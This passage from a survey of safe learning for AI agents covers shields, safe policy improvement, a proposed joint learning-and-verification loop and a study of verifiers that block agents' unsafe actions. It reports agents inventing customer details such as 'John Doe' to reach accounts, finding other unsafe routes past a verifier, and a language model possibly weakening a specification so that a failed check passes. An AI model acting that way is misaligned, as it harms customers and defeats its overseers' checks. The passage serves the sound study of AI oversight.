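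Engineers could compute the shield for the slipperiest ground they expect, but the agent would then have to give up square 3 on firm ground too. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes dependence on a model as a general weakness of methods that build verification into training. These methods need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, need to know the environment's full dynamics, or do not scale to large domains. ProbGuard, the monitor for household agents, works from recordings instead, but it only estimates the risk.

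### Safe policy improvement

Another approach is to compare each new policy with the one it would replace. As Delgrange explains, safe policy improvement keeps a set of all the environment models that are consistent with the data and accepts an update only if it can certify an improvement under every one of them. In its weakest form, where a tie is enough, the rule for replacing policy π with π′ is

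V(π′, M) ≥ V(π, M) for every model M in the set

where V is the expected performance.

Suppose a rover's present grip has succeeded in 9,100 of 10,000 attempts and a new grip in 95 of 100. The Wilson formula used for the sample-collecting rover gives 99% ranges of 0.902–0.917 for the present grip's success rate and 0.861–0.983 for the new one's. The new grip has the higher observed success rate, but it is worse in some plausible models, so the rover keeps the present one. If the new grip had succeeded in 950 of 1,000 attempts, its range would be 0.929–0.965, entirely above the present grip's, and the rover could switch.

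The rule keeps the new grip out of service until engineers have data from those 900 extra attempts, so they need a simulator or supervised trials to collect it. Delgrange notes that the established methods require extensive data and do not scale to general state spaces. Recent work has extended the theory to deep neural networks, but he reports that this work does not yet offer practical algorithms in which the agent uses its world model to choose actions.

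The guarantee is also relative to the old policy, so if the old policy violates a requirement, a new one that violates it slightly less often will pass. If the environment has just shifted, data from before the shift may rule out the model that is now correct.

### Joining learning and verification

In most of these methods, verification comes after learning or relies on a model fixed in advance. Delgrange proposes a single loop in which the agent learns a policy and a checkable model of its environment together. The proposal has four parts:

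- a program derives the reward from a formal specification, so that the agent trains on the same requirement that the verifier checks;
- the verifier runs throughout training, and when the safety margin gets too small it can reject an update or send the agent to collect more data;
- the agent keeps estimating how far its model differs from the real environment;
- in unfamiliar situations, a language model writes a new model as a program and revises it when the verifier finds errors.

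Delgrange illustrates this with a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse. The robot finds a shortcut it has rarely used, and its model predicts no collisions there because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that use the shortcut. The verifier would mark the route as uncertified for lack of data.

This is a research agenda from a conference track for speculative ideas. It contains no experiments, though parts of the loop exist separately. Delgrange acknowledges that the generated programs may be inconsistent, that verification may be too slow for repeated revision, and that errors may grow as the model and the specification drift. When a corridor is blocked, the language model is supposed to revise the specification as well as the program. This adds a further risk, because weakening the requirement could turn a failed check into a pass without making the robot safer.

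### Blocked actions and completed tasks

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how blocking an agent's unsafe actions affects its tasks. In simulated customer-service work for an airline and a shop, agents had to verify customers' identities and get consent before making irreversible changes. The agents ran on two fairly small language models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. The same model, with different instructions, acted as a verifier that could reject a proposed action and explain why. After three rejections in one turn, the last proposal went ahead, but this happened in fewer than 1.5% of episodes with a verifier.

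In the shop, the verifier for GPT-OSS-20B intercepted 94.1% of forbidden proposals. But agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and without a violation in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, domain and design. The table compares agents without a verifier to agents whose verifier had the company's rules.

| Model and domain | Safe completions, no verifier | Safe completions, verifier | Unsafe completions, no verifier | Unsafe completions, verifier |
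|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 0.0% | 0.6% | 21.2% | 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 4.7% | 28.0% | 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

Dantas and colleagues attribute the low figure to agents finding other unsafe routes, and note that nobody has replicated the study. But the table shows that safe completions were already close to zero without a verifier, which seems a simpler explanation for most of the low figure. Blocking did little to fix this, and it roughly doubled or tripled the number of tokens the agents used.

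Most of the violations in the shop involved invented details. When one customer hesitated to share personal information, an agent without a verifier searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the system gave it access to an account. A verifier would presumably have allowed the search, because its instructions were to approve every customer search. GPT-OSS-20B invented details in 93.7% of its episodes in the shop, which is hard to reconcile with a 94% interception rate unless that rate excludes most of these violations. Sah and colleagues propose using ordinary code to reject any identifier that has not appeared earlier in the session.

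They also conclude that agents rarely recover after a rejection. Agents succeeded in 18.7% of episodes with a rejection and no other error, but in only 21.3% of episodes with no error. Much of the apparent failure to recover therefore comes from the models' general weakness at these tasks, and stronger models might do much better. In one airline episode, the verifier stopped an improper refund, and the agent correctly explained the rule and passed the customer to a human.

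An agent that refuses every task would get a perfect score if only violations were counted. The household agent came close to this when ProbGuard stopped it at the strictest threshold. Counting safe completions, unsafe completions and failures separately shows whether prevented violations became safe completions or failures. For GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, unsafe completions fell by 7.3 percentage points with the verifier, while safe completions rose by 4.0 points and failures by 3.3. These differences are uncertain because there were only three runs per design.

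Even this split misses some harm, because an agent can break a rule and then fail the task. GLM-4-9B invented details in 68.9% of its airline episodes but completed fewer than 30% of the tasks, so most of those violations occurred in tasks that count only as failures.
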